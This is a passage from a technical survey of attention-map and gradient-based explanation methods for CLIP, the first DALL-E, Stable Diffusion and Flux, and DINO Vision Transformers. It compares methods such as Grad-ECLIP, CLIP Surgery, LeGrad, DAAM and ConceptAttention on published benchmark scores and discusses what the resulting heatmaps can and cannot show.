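Zhao and colleagues tested word heatmaps on captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They deleted words one at a time, most highlighted first, and measured how well CLIP could still find the right photograph. Deleting important words should make retrieval worse, so a lower score is better. Raw attention scored 0.284, rollout 0.122 and Grad-ECLIP 0.100. They also rebuilt the caption by adding the most highlighted words first, where a higher score is better. Here the scores were 0.007, 0.105 and 0.129. Raw attention ranked the words very badly. Rollout did much better, which suggests that the build-up on the start marker does not by itself ruin the ranking of the actual words.

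Another kind of word map compares the image vector with each text token's final state. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the end token was most often the best match. This is unsurprising, because training aligns only that token with images. Words for visible objects often came second or third, and "in" and "of" sometimes scored highly too. Such a map does depend on the image, but it compares the image with word states that CLIP never uses in its score.

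### Comparing each patch with the caption

The simplest caption-dependent map of the picture applies the same idea to patches. It takes the final state of patch $j$, projects it as CLIP projects the class token to get $p_j$, and computes

$$M_j(T)=\cos(p_j,F_T)$$

The formula contains no attention weights, although attention influences $p_j$. It adds a direct comparison with the text, so "a dog" and "a cat" produce different maps.

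Li and colleagues found that these maps often highlight the background instead of the named object, so a map for "dog" might highlight the lawn. They measured the average score on the object minus the average score elsewhere, on a scale from −100 to 100. The result was negative for all five versions of CLIP on all four datasets, ranging from −9.9 to −27.9.

They blame the reversal on attention between patches. Queries and keys come from different learned matrices than values, and nothing in CLIP's training tells a patch to attend to other parts of the same object. In the last layer, they observed, the patch that best matched the caption often attended to regions with a different meaning. Their remedy, known as CLIP Surgery, replaces the comparison of queries with keys by a comparison of values with values:

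$$\text{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

Here $s$ is a scaling factor. Each patch now mixes mainly with itself and with patches that have similar values. The new computation runs alongside the original one from the seventh layer on. It skips the feed-forward networks, whose outputs Li and colleagues found to be far from the text vectors of the correct labels.

A second change deals with bright spots that appear for almost any caption. Li and colleagues noticed that an empty caption produced much the same spots. They therefore multiply the patch and text vectors channel by channel, average the products over all labels in the list, and subtract this average before adding up the channels:

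$$S_{jt}=\sum_c\left(p_{jc}\,F_{tc}-r_{jc}\right)$$

where $t$ is a label, $c$ a channel and $r_{jc}$ the average, which gives more weight to labels that match the picture well. As a result, the map for "dog" depends partly on which other labels are in the list. When there is only one caption, they subtract the result for an empty one.

On one dataset, the first change raised the difference between object and background from −16.7 to 31.2, and the second raised it to 34.3. Replacing the attention computation in only the last layer still gave a difference of 29.1, which supports their diagnosis of the reversal.

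CLIP's similarity score uses the class token's final state and ignores the final states of the patches. The patch map can therefore be reversed even when the class token draws mainly on the dog, so a reversed map does not show that CLIP's answers rely on the background. For the same reason, a corrected map is not necessarily faithful. Zhao and colleagues object that such similarity maps may highlight features that the final prediction does not use, and that changing the architecture makes the explanation harder to interpret.

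### Weighting attention by its effect on the score

Gradients offer a way to include the caption while staying closer to the computation of the score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. If $y$ is the output to explain (for CLIP, the similarity with a chosen caption), each layer's table becomes

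$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}\odot A\right)^{+}\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entries in the same position, the plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The method starts with the identity matrix, $R=I$, and updates it at each layer:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$$

The class token's row of the final $R$ gives the image heatmap. In the text encoder, the end token's row gives the word heatmap.

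If we ignore the division by the vectors' lengths, the gradient for "a dog" in the dog and cat photograph is 1 on the dog patch and 0 on the others. The products for the dog, cat and wall patches are 0.5, 0 and 0. For "a cat", they are 0, 0.3 and 0. Both maps then show what each patch contributed. The update otherwise resembles rollout, but heads that don't affect the score count less than those that do. Chefer and colleagues have further rules for models in which words and patches attend to each other, but CLIP doesn't require them.

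Their published experiments did not include CLIP. With DETR, an object detector, they turned the heatmaps into object outlines. These reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. They released a separate notebook for CLIP, linked from the copy of their project description on Ecosyste.ms. A student-built demo on Hugging Face applies the rule to both the image and the caption, with a warning that such methods can only estimate the model's behaviour.

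CLIP relevance maps also depend on software settings. The Towhee library's function for computing them starts at layer 11 by default in both encoders. This is the last layer of a 12-layer encoder, since layers are numbered from zero. Starting there reduces the method to $R=I+\bar A$, so it no longer traces information through earlier layers.

**Grad-ECLIP.** Zhao and colleagues deliberately use only the last layer for images. If $o$ is the attention output for the class token, the score of patch $j$ is

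$$H_j=\text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_j\,v_{jc}\right),\qquad \lambda_j=\Phi(q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_j)$$

ReLU sets negative results to zero, and $\Phi$ rescales the matches between the class token's query and the patches' keys to between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, $\sum_c(\partial S/\partial o_c)\,v_{jc}$ is the gradient of the similarity with respect to the attention weight on patch $j$. Grad-ECLIP would therefore equal the last-layer term of the bi-modal rule if there were only one head and $\lambda_j$ were the ordinary attention weight.

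Grad-ECLIP differs mainly in avoiding softmax. Zhao and colleagues found CLIP's attention so concentrated that softmax hid most of the useful regions. Match scores of 16, 8 and 0 become 0.9997, 0.0003 and almost 0 under softmax, but 1, 0.5 and 0 under $\Phi$. The resulting map is easier to read, though $\lambda_j$ is no longer the weight the model used. Zhao and colleagues also run the attention layer with one head instead of several, so the map explains a slightly altered CLIP.

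They tested the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting the most highlighted pixels first, or inserting them first into an empty picture. Each of the 100 steps changed 0.5 percent of the pixels. The scores are CLIP's average accuracy over the steps, with the correct class name as the caption:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 |
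| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| Bi-modal rule | 0.336 | 0.361 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP with $\lambda_j=1$ | 0.254 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |

Setting $\lambda_j$ to 1 removes the attention weighting but barely changes the scores, so most of Grad-ECLIP's advantage on this test comes from the gradients and value vectors. The weighting matters more with MS COCO captions, where removing it worsens the deletion score for finding the right text from 0.155 to 0.183.

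CLIP Surgery matches Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does worse on deletion. When the task was to find the right MS COCO photograph, its deletion score was 0.179, slightly worse than raw attention's 0.171 (lower is better). Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions miss the most important pixels. A method can therefore locate an object well but still rank the pixels within it poorly.

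Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy rose from 67.6 percent without heatmaps to 80.0 percent with them. But the round with heatmaps always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided; a two-sided test would give about 0.066.

**LeGrad.** Bousselham and colleagues drop the attention weights and use their gradients as the map. For each layer $l$, they compute the match $s^l$ between the caption and the average of that layer's tokens. Patch $j$ then receives

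$$E_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_l\frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h,i}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{hij}}\right)^{+}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads and $n$ the number of patches. The sum over $i$ covers every token that can attend to patch $j$, not only the class token.

A gradient shows what would happen if an attention weight increased, not what the patch contributed. In the dog and cat calculation, the gradient for "a cat" on the cat patch would be 1 even if that patch received only 0.01 of the attention. LeGrad would highlight the patch just as strongly, while the bi-modal rule would give it 0.01.

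In a test of finding named objects in photographs, LeGrad scored 48.4 on a version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches, against 8.8 for rollout and 0.9 for raw attention. The test probably exaggerates the difference because it keeps only the parts of a map that exceed half its maximum. Raw attention tends to have a few extremely bright patches, often in the background, so little else is kept. The gap was much smaller when Bousselham and colleagues erased the most highlighted regions first. On that test, where lower is better, LeGrad scored 14.0, the bi-modal rule 17.7 and raw attention 20.2. A method from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, which splits the image vector by head and position, scored 14.3.

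Results from different papers are hard to compare because methods with the same name can differ. Grad-CAM, a gradient method for convolutional networks, is a common baseline. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the next-to-last layer, while Bousselham and colleagues, in the object-finding test, tried several layers and kept the best. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that use Grad-CAM or similar methods on Vision Transformers and found that most do not fully describe how they adapted the method.

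### What a bright region means for a caption

CLIP produces a similarity score even for a false caption, and caption-dependent methods will explain that score too. When Zhao and colleagues entered "white horse" for a picture of horses that weren't white, Grad-ECLIP highlighted the horses. It highlighted nothing for "white" alone. The map for "white horse" therefore shows which part of the picture raised the score, but not whether the description is correct.

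A map's peak value before rescaling can help show how well a word matches the image. In *Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) use Grad-ECLIP maps to improve CLIP's patch features, which they consider weak because training optimises only the class token. For a photograph captioned "Beer and bananas are prepared for dinner on Tuesday", the maps peaked at 0.21 for "bananas" and 0.11 for "beer", but only 0.04 for "dinner" and 0.02 for "Tuesday". Rescaling each map from 0 to 1 would make all four peaks equally bright.

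Adding outside knowledge can make a map look better while hiding the model's mistakes. In *MATEX*, Imran, Lee and Lee (2026) combine CLIP's gradients and attention with fixed zones for phrases in chest X-ray reports, such as "left base". They explain that the zone will shift the map towards the correct area if the model's own attribution falls on an unrelated one. But a radiologist checking the model would want to see that error. Their example zones also place the right lung on the right of the image, whereas a conventional chest X-ray shows the patient's right lung on the left.

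### Blocking attention to parts of the picture

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, change the attention instead of reading it. They sort the patches into groups with similar final states, then block attention to one group at a time in every head and layer. If the similarity falls from $s$ to $s_k$ when group $k$ is blocked, the group's importance is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_m (s-s_m)}$$

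The method needs a separate encoder run for each group, but it measures an actual change in CLIP's output. On the ImageNet test, it scored 0.181 for deletion and 0.418 for insertion, better than Grad-ECLIP on both.

Agarwal and colleagues then used it to investigate how often the background causes CLIP's mistakes. For each misclassified picture, they checked whether the map for the wrong answer overlapped more with the object or with the background. In the version with 16-pixel patches, the background accounted for 9.1 percent of errors on ImageNet, while confusion between similar classes, such as chimpanzee and siamang, accounted for 46.6 percent. The preference for background in CLIP's patch-to-text maps is therefore a poor guide to why it makes mistakes.

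For a harder test, they built COVAR, a benchmark that places objects from 33 classes against 20 types of background and varies their size, viewpoint and other properties. Across 18 CLIP-type models, the share of background errors ranged from 14.0 to 36.0 percent when only the background changed, and from 28.4 to 50.7 percent when the objects also varied in size.

These shares depend on the heatmaps being right and on a rule that assigns each error to the object or the background. An unusual background can cause an error even when the map mainly highlights the object. For the original CLIP with 16-pixel patches, changing the backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points, but only 15.6 percent of the errors on the new pictures counted as background errors. The image-editing model that produced the new pictures may have caused some of that drop.

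## What can attention maps show in DALL-E and other image generators?

The first DALL-E processes the caption and the picture in one transformer, so unlike CLIP, it has attention weights between words and parts of the picture. Its input is up to 256 text tokens followed by 1,024 image tokens. The image tokens form a 32 × 32 grid, and each is one of 8,192 possible codes for an area of roughly 8 × 8 pixels. DALL-E predicts them one at a time, row by row from the top left, using the caption and the image tokens it has already produced. Ramesh and colleagues built the transformer with 64 layers of 62 attention heads each, or 3,968 heads in total.

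The order in which DALL-E predicts the parts of an image limits what an attention map can show. When it predicts a piece of sky at the top of the picture, a dog further down has not been generated yet, so no attention head can attend to it.

### Stripes that come from the design

In every layer, an image token can attend to the whole caption but to only some of the earlier image tokens. A fixed mask rules out the others, which get a weight of zero whatever they contain. DALL-E uses three masks:

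| Mask | Number of layers | Earlier image tokens within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 47 | The previous 32, back to the one directly above |
| Column | 16 (layers 2, 6, 10 and so on) | Those above it in the same column, at most 31 |
| Convolutional | 1 (the last) | Those in an 11 × 11 square around it, at most 60 |

Suppose a head in a row layer spreads its attention evenly over everything the mask allows, regardless of content. For the token in row 16, column 10, that means 256 text positions, 32 earlier image tokens and the token itself, each with a weight of 1/289. Drawn over the picture, these weights form a bright horizontal strip of 33 squares, and the other 991 squares are black. The same head in a column layer would produce a vertical stripe. Only differences in brightness among the permitted squares can reflect the picture's content.

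Two details of the software could mislead someone drawing the maps. Ramesh and colleagues swap the rows and columns of the image tokens in column layers to use the hardware better, so a program that doesn't swap them back would draw the vertical stripe horizontally. The convolutional mask also wraps around at the edges, which lets a token on the left edge attend to tokens on the far right.

Text and image tokens share one softmax, so more attention to one leaves less for the other. When a caption is shorter than 256 tokens, DALL-E fills the empty positions with learned padding tokens, which can also receive attention. With a caption of 10 tokens, the evenly spread head gives 85 percent of its attention to padding, 11 percent to the picture and 3 percent to the caption, which a map of the picture alone would not show. Padding may also affect the picture. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context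 Image Generation* (2026) cites work by Toker and colleagues that found this effect in later generators.

The transformer's attention maps also can't explain why the final picture was chosen over other candidates. For most of the samples in their paper, Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 pictures per caption, then used CLIP to pick the best match.

### What outsiders can inspect

Nobody outside OpenAI can look for these stripes in the original model. OpenAI's *DALL-E* code repository contains only the network that converts between pixels and image tokens, and OpenAI states there that it omits the transformer. The attention diagrams in the 2021 paper show the masks of a hypothetical miniature version with 6 text tokens and 16 image tokens. An outsider's heatmap labelled "DALL-E attention" must therefore come from a replica or a different model.

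Researchers who want to experiment on DALL-E use public replicas. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a benchmark of food pictures and captions, used minDALL-E and another small public version because the original weights were unavailable. A replica can have a different attention structure from the original. According to the survey *RenAIssance* (2023), DALL-E mini uses BART, a language model with a separate text encoder, and a different network from the original's for producing image tokens. Its image tokens attend to the encoded words in a separate step, so the attention weights for words and image tokens are computed in separate softmaxes. Attention maps from DALL-E mini may be informative about that model, but they are not evidence about the original DALL-E's attention heads.

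DALL-E 2 (2022) and DALL-E 3 (2023) differ greatly from the first model. Both use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. DALL-E 2 first predicts a CLIP image vector from the caption, then generates a picture to match it. OpenAI's technical account of DALL-E 3 mainly covers its training on more detailed captions.

OpenAI released neither model's weights, so outsiders could change a word in the prompt and compare the pictures, but they could not read any attention weights. Even those comparisons have become harder. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 12 May 2026 as the date developers would lose access to both models, and Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that the version inside ChatGPT would follow in August. OpenAI now offers a newer generator through ChatGPT, Codex and its API (*Introducing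 Images 2.6*, 2026).

### Cross-attention in diffusion models

Much of the research on attention in image generators uses Stable Diffusion rather than DALL-E. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model whose weights Stability AI made public in 2022. Its CLIP text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. A second network, the U-Net, then removes noise from a compressed version of the picture over several dozen steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

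Stable Diffusion's U-Net takes in the prompt through cross-attention. The queries come from positions in the picture, and the keys and values come from the text tokens. A softmax gives a table $M$, in which $M_{ij}$ is the weight that image position $i$ gives to text token $j$. Each row adds up to 1. The map for a word is a column of this table, whereas the usual map for a Vision Transformer is a row of its attention table. The column contains the weights that all positions give to the word, so it shows which parts of the picture attended to it.

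Each position divides its attention among the words in the prompt, so the brightness of one word's map depends on the other words. For example, in an image generated from "monkey with hat walking", a position on the hat might have scores of 2 for "hat", 1 for "monkey" and 0 for the other two words. Softmax then gives "hat" a weight of 0.61. Adding another word with a score of 2, with the other scores unchanged, would lower this to 0.38. The map for "hat" would become dimmer at that position even though the position matched the word just as well.

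### DAAM on one prompt

A single picture involves thousands of these tables. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced a standard way to combine them, called diffusion attentive attribution maps, or DAAM. For "hat" in the monkey prompt, it works as follows:

1. **Collect.** At each denoising step, save the column for "hat" from every cross-attention head. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion has 128 such heads, so a run of 30 steps yields 3,840 small maps.
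2. **Upscale.** The U-Net works at several resolutions, so enlarge every map to the size of the picture, using smooth interpolation.
3. **Sum.** Add up the enlarged maps over all heads, layers and steps.
4. **Threshold, if a sharp outline is needed.** Keep the pixels whose total is at least a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the highest total.

For word $k$, the first three steps amount to

$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_{t,l,h}\text{up}\!\left(M^{(t,l,h)}_{\cdot k}\right)(x,y)$$

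where $t$ is the denoising step, $l$ the layer, $h$ the head and "up" the enlargement. Suppose "hat" receives an average weight of 0.30 on the hat, 0.10 on the monkey's face and 0.05 on the background. The totals are then 1,152, 384 and 192. With $\tau=0.4$ the cut-off is 461 and only the hat remains, but with $\tau=0.3$ it is 346 and the outline for "hat" includes the face.

Tang and colleagues chose attention partly because the alternatives were impractical. Gradient methods would need a separate backward pass for every pixel across all the steps, and small changes to the input produced very different pictures. DAAM gives every head and step equal weight in its sum, regardless of how much each affected the result.

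Combining maps across steps also hides when a word's attention settled. In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) kept the maps for each step separate, using 60 prompts and 16 random starting points per prompt. In their examples, the maps shifted most in the early steps and changed little in the late ones. They call attention an attribution signal and warn that viewers may mistake the maps for proof of causation.

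### How DAAM scored

Tang and colleagues tested whether the maps land on the right objects by generating 100 pictures from ordinary captions and outlining by hand every object that the caption named. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the outline as a percentage of the total area the two cover together. At $\tau=0.4$, DAAM averaged 64.8 on 80 common types of object. Marking the whole picture scored 20.4, and STEGO, a method that learns to divide pictures into objects without labels, scored 35.8. Mask R-CNN, which learned from labelled outlines, scored 82.9. On another 100 pictures, generated from captions with shuffled nouns, DAAM still scored 60.8.

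The comparison with STEGO favours DAAM, which gets the names of the objects to look for from the prompt. The result still shows that a noun's map usually covers the object the noun names. But it measures only location, and a map can outline the hat without showing how much of the hat came from the word "hat" rather than from "monkey", the random noise or what the U-Net had already generated.

For words that have no outline, such as "running", Tang and colleagues asked 50 people to rate the maps on a five-point scale. They dropped every example that any of its three raters considered too abstract. Mean scores for the remaining kinds of word ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, where 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good". Nouns, verbs and adjectives scored higher than numerals and adverbs. These ratings measure plausibility, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge was their aim in this part of the study.

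The maps also revealed problems in the pictures. When a prompt asked for two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", both appeared in 52 percent of pictures, compared with 61 percent for unrelated pairs. The maps of similar pairs also overlapped about twice as much. Where overlap was high, no more than 36 percent of pictures were correct. The overlap may not be the cause, because if the model draws only one animal, the maps for both words may highlight it.

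More surprisingly, the maps for adjectives covered a larger area than the maps for the nouns they described, although one would expect the map for "rusty" in "a rusty shovel" to stay within the shovel. Across 1,000 prompts, the adjective's map covered 78 percent of the noun's map, while the noun's map covered only 62 percent of the adjective's.

Tang and colleagues then changed the adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", freezing the attention maps to keep the layout the same. With "wooden" instead of "rusty", the shed turned wooden too, and with "metallic" it turned grey. In these examples the broad map corresponded to a real effect on the background, but cross-attention to the adjective may not have caused all of it. "Shed" comes after "rusty" in the prompt, so the text encoder could already have mixed some of the meaning of "rusty" into the token for "shed".

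### Swapping the maps

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) introduced the freezing technique in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. Their evidence is of a different kind from DAAM's because they changed the attention weights in Imagen, a Google diffusion model, and observed the effect on the picture.

Suppose the first prompt is "lemon cake" and the second is "pumpkin cake". Generating both from the same random noise normally gives two cakes with different shapes and settings. Hertz and colleagues ran both prompts side by side and, at each step, replaced the attention weights of the second run with those of the first. They kept the second run's value vectors, which carry the content of the words. If $M$ and $V$ are the weights and values for "lemon cake" and $M^{*}$ and $V^{*}$ those for "pumpkin cake", the cross-attention outputs are

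$$\text{lemon: } MV,\qquad \text{pumpkin: } M^{*}V^{*},\qquad \text{edited: } MV^{*}$$

The edited picture shows a pumpkin cake with the shape and surroundings of the lemon cake. The edited and unedited pumpkin runs start from the same noise and prompt, so the swapped weights must cause the difference in layout.

The result also depends on how many steps use the swapped weights. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and swapped the weights at every step, the model drew a bicycle again. Stopping the swap partway let it draw a car. They conclude that the early steps largely fix the composition, which agrees with the timing that Xiao and Legrady later observed. In another example, they transferred only the weights for "butterfly", and the butterfly stayed the same while its surroundings changed, which ties that word's weights to the butterfly's appearance.

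The evidence for an effect on layout is therefore strong, although it consists of example pictures without a success rate. But a word's heatmap may not measure the word's contribution. The same weights produced a lemon cake, a pumpkin cake and a pasta cake, so someone who saw only the weights could not tell which cake they had produced. The swap also used each head's weights separately at each step. Hertz and colleagues averaged the maps only to display them, so the experiment did not test the averaged heatmap that a viewer sees.

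They came closer to testing a word's contribution by multiplying its attention weights by a number between −2 and 2. Raising the weights for "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball" made the ball fluffier, and lowering them made it less fluffy. The word clearly influences the picture through these weights. But the multiplication applies to the whole picture at once, so it cannot confirm that the word had the most effect where its map is brightest.

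### Words that carry other words

A map for "pool" shows where in the picture the image generator used the token for "pool". That token may hold more than the word's meaning, because the text encoder lets tokens exchange information before the generator receives them. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) examined what each token contains after this exchange. They encoded a full prompt, replaced all but one word or phrase with padding, and generated a picture from what remained. For "a pool by a table", the token for "pool" alone produced a pool table.

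This kind of mixing was fairly uncommon in FLUX-schnell, a recent generator with a text encoder called T5. In 11 percent of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, one carried visible information from the other. Mixing mattered far more in 110 prompts chosen because they invite misreadings. The text encoder had already given the ambiguous word the wrong meaning in 93 percent of those cases. Encoding the word without the misleading context and putting it back into the prompt cut misreadings from 94 to 14 percent. A cross-attention map for "pool" could highlight the pool table precisely without showing that "table" had changed the meaning of "pool".

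Longer words are also difficult to map because the encoder can split them into several tokens. It splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican when Kaplan and colleagues tried each piece alone. Someone who maps the wrong piece, or averages all three, may miss the token that matters.

In generators with a CLIP text encoder, much of a prompt's meaning is stored outside the tokens for its words. Kaplan and colleagues tested SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, and found that 55 percent of words and phrases had no token that could produce the named thing by itself, compared with 11 percent in FLUX-schnell. The end-of-text token alone produced a picture that matched the whole prompt 62 percent of the time, while the full prompt did so 73 percent of the time. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP-type text encoders. A DAAM map for "dog" counts only attention to the "dog" token,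 so it omits any information about the dog that came from the end-of-text token.

### Diffusion transformers and ConceptAttention

Newer generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. Text and image tokens attend to each other in one joint operation, much as in the first DALL-E but without its fixed order. Researchers can still extract a single word's map from the joint attention matrix. *RegionRoute* (2026), a method for applying a style to part of an image, takes the attention weights from image positions to the style words in a version of Flux and averages them over heads and layers. According to *MMDiff* (2026), averaging over every word of a prompt blurs the map because the average includes articles and punctuation.

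Joint attention makes attention maps harder to interpret than they are in Stable Diffusion, because each layer updates the text tokens with information from the picture. By the middle of the network, the token for "dog" also contains information from parts of the image. Getting a map for a word that isn't in the prompt is also hard, since adding the word would change the picture.

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get around this by adding extra tokens that only observe. A user names some concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". Their tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another, but the image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture stays the same. In each layer the concept tokens produce

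$$o_c=\text{softmax}(q_c k_{xc}^{\top})\,v_{xc}$$

where $q_c$ contains the concepts' queries, and $k_{xc}$ and $v_{xc}$ the keys and values of image and concepts together. The map then compares these outputs with the outputs $o_x$ of the image tokens:

$$\phi=\text{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top})$$

The softmax runs over the concepts, so the map for "dog" depends on which other concepts the user listed. The final map is the average over the last 10 of the 18 joint layers. The method compares the outputs of the attention operation, which incorporate the value vectors, whereas DAAM displays attention weights.

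Helbling and colleagues tested it on real photographs, which they partly covered with noise so that the generator could process them. The scores are average IoU on photographs with one main object and on photographs with several types of object:

| Method | Generator | One main object | Several types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | not tested |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 11.0 |
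| Raw cross-attention | Flux | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 51.4 |

The last two rows use the same generator, so a better model cannot explain the gain over raw cross-attention. Comparing value vectors directly scored only 29.7 with one main object, which suggests that the useful information is in the mixture that attention produces. The test with several types of object is more demanding. With a single object, even DINO's attention, which receives no text, scored 69.4, presumably because finding the most prominent object was often enough.

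ConceptAttention locates things well, but it cannot explain why a generator drew them, because its concept tokens have no influence on the picture and the concept need not appear in the prompt. A map for "sun" can show where Flux represents something sun-like. Finding out whether the word "sunrise", the word "beach" or the random noise put it there requires changing the prompt or the weights.

### Choosing heads before averaging

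DAAM may also blur its maps by treating all heads equally. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, rank the heads by how strongly they respond to a concept and average the maps from only the top ones. To rank them, they feed each head words from 34 concepts, such as animals and electronics, while the model generates unrelated pictures. At each step, they give each head a point for the concept that receives the most attention in it.

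They tested this on 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten for each of ten animals, with outlines from an automatic segmentation tool. The table lists average IoU, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for three thresholds:

| Heads averaged | $\tau=0.3$ | $\tau=0.4$ | $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| Top 20 for animals | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| Top 30 | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
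| Top 40 | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| Bottom 30 | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The gap between the top 30 and bottom 30 heads is large enough to suggest that the ranking reflects a real difference between heads. The evidence for an improvement over DAAM is weaker. With 30 heads, the method beats DAAM by 0.023 at the best threshold, but with 20 or 40 heads it does worse than DAAM at that threshold. Park and colleagues chose 30 after comparing all three numbers on the same animal pictures, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and one concept.

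In one picture, a model asked for "a mouse and other office objects" on a desk drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the 30 attention heads associated with animals highlighted the rodent and the 30 associated with electronics highlighted the computer mouse, while DAAM highlighted both. Separating the heads helped to expose the double meaning, but a viewer who saw only the maps from the animal heads could not have told that the word was also linked to the device.

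## Why are attention maps treated as free explanations?

A Vision Transformer has to compute attention weights to classify a picture, so making a map from them takes almost no extra computation. The weights are also the actual numbers the model used to mix its value vectors, whereas some other methods fit a simple substitute to the model's outputs and explain the substitute. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2024) lists "Part of the decision-making process" as the advantage of attention maps. The alternative it considers also takes the value vectors into account, but needs additional calculations.

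Attention maps also require fewer decisions from the user. Most attribution methods compare the picture with a reference input, and different references can produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey list several candidates, such as an input of zeros, the average input or a blurred copy of the picture. Attention weights need no reference input or random sampling. Each row of attention weights also adds up to 1, so it is easy to read a weight of 0.3 on the dog's head as 30 percent of the reason for "dog".

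### The cost in passes

A forward pass is one run of a picture through the model. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes roughly twice as long. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, measured a speed of 312 pictures per second for ViT-B/16 on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card. At that speed, classifying 50,000 photographs takes under three minutes, and explaining the answers adds approximately the following:

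| Method | Extra work per picture | Extra time for 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention map | None | Almost none |
| Gradient for one class | 1 backward pass | 5 minutes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes | 6.7 hours |
| Hiding each patch in turn | 196 forward passes | 8.7 hours |
| Exact Shapley values | About $10^{59}$ forward passes | Out of reach |

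Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a series of pictures that fade from the comparison picture to the photograph. A Shapley value averages a patch's contribution over every possible combination of the other patches, so people estimate it from a sample. Hiding each patch in turn takes one run of the model per patch, while an attention map takes only one run in total, so the difference grows as patches get smaller. ViT-B/8 divides a picture into 784 patches and processes 63 pictures per second, so hiding each patch in turn would take about 12 seconds per picture, or about a week for 50,000 pictures.

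Attention maps take less compute than gradient maps partly because they aren't specific to a class. Gradient maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes need 1,000 backward passes per picture, while a single attention map is used for every class and so can't show differences between them.

Some evidence suggests that the maps can also pick up real causes. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), researchers planted patches designed to mislead the classifier DeiT, so they knew what had changed its answer. The rollout maps highlighted those patches. When natural noise corrupted a patch instead, DeiT attended to it less. But a patch designed to mislead the classifier may work by capturing attention, so the result may not extend to ordinary photographs.

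### DINO's outlines

The best-known argument for attention maps in vision comes from DINO, by Caron and colleagues. Two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of a photograph. The student learns to reproduce the output of the teacher, whose parameters are a moving average of the student's. The training data has no labels for what the picture shows or where the object is, yet the class token's attention in the last layer often traces the object's outline. Different heads attend to different things, including a small flag and partly hidden bushes.

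To measure this, Caron and colleagues turned the attention maps into masks. Each mask held 60 percent of the attention, and they compared it with hand-drawn outlines in PASCAL VOC12, a collection of everyday photographs. The score is the Jaccard similarity, another name for intersection over union, in percent:

| Training | 16-pixel patches (ViT-S/16) | 8-pixel patches (ViT-S/8) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, without labels | 45.9 | 44.7 |
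| With labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| Random baseline | 22.0 | 21.8 |

DINO's masks are much better than the supervised model's, but still rough. A score of 45.9 means that the mask and the object overlap in less than half of their combined area. The paper's example masks also come from each model's best head, which a user can't identify without knowing where the object is.

Later work suggests that clean outlines depend on the training method, the layer and the architecture. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the 60 percent procedure at every layer, again with the best head. Three other label-free training methods gave masks comparable to DINO's. The late layers of supervised models and CLIP did much worse, but their early and middle layers came closer. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) found object outlines in a different architecture, CRATE, after ordinary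 training with labels. According to *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), training DeiT to resist tiny malicious changes to its input made its heads' maps cleaner and more varied. DINO's successor, DINOv2, no longer produced clean maps.

### Finding the object and using it

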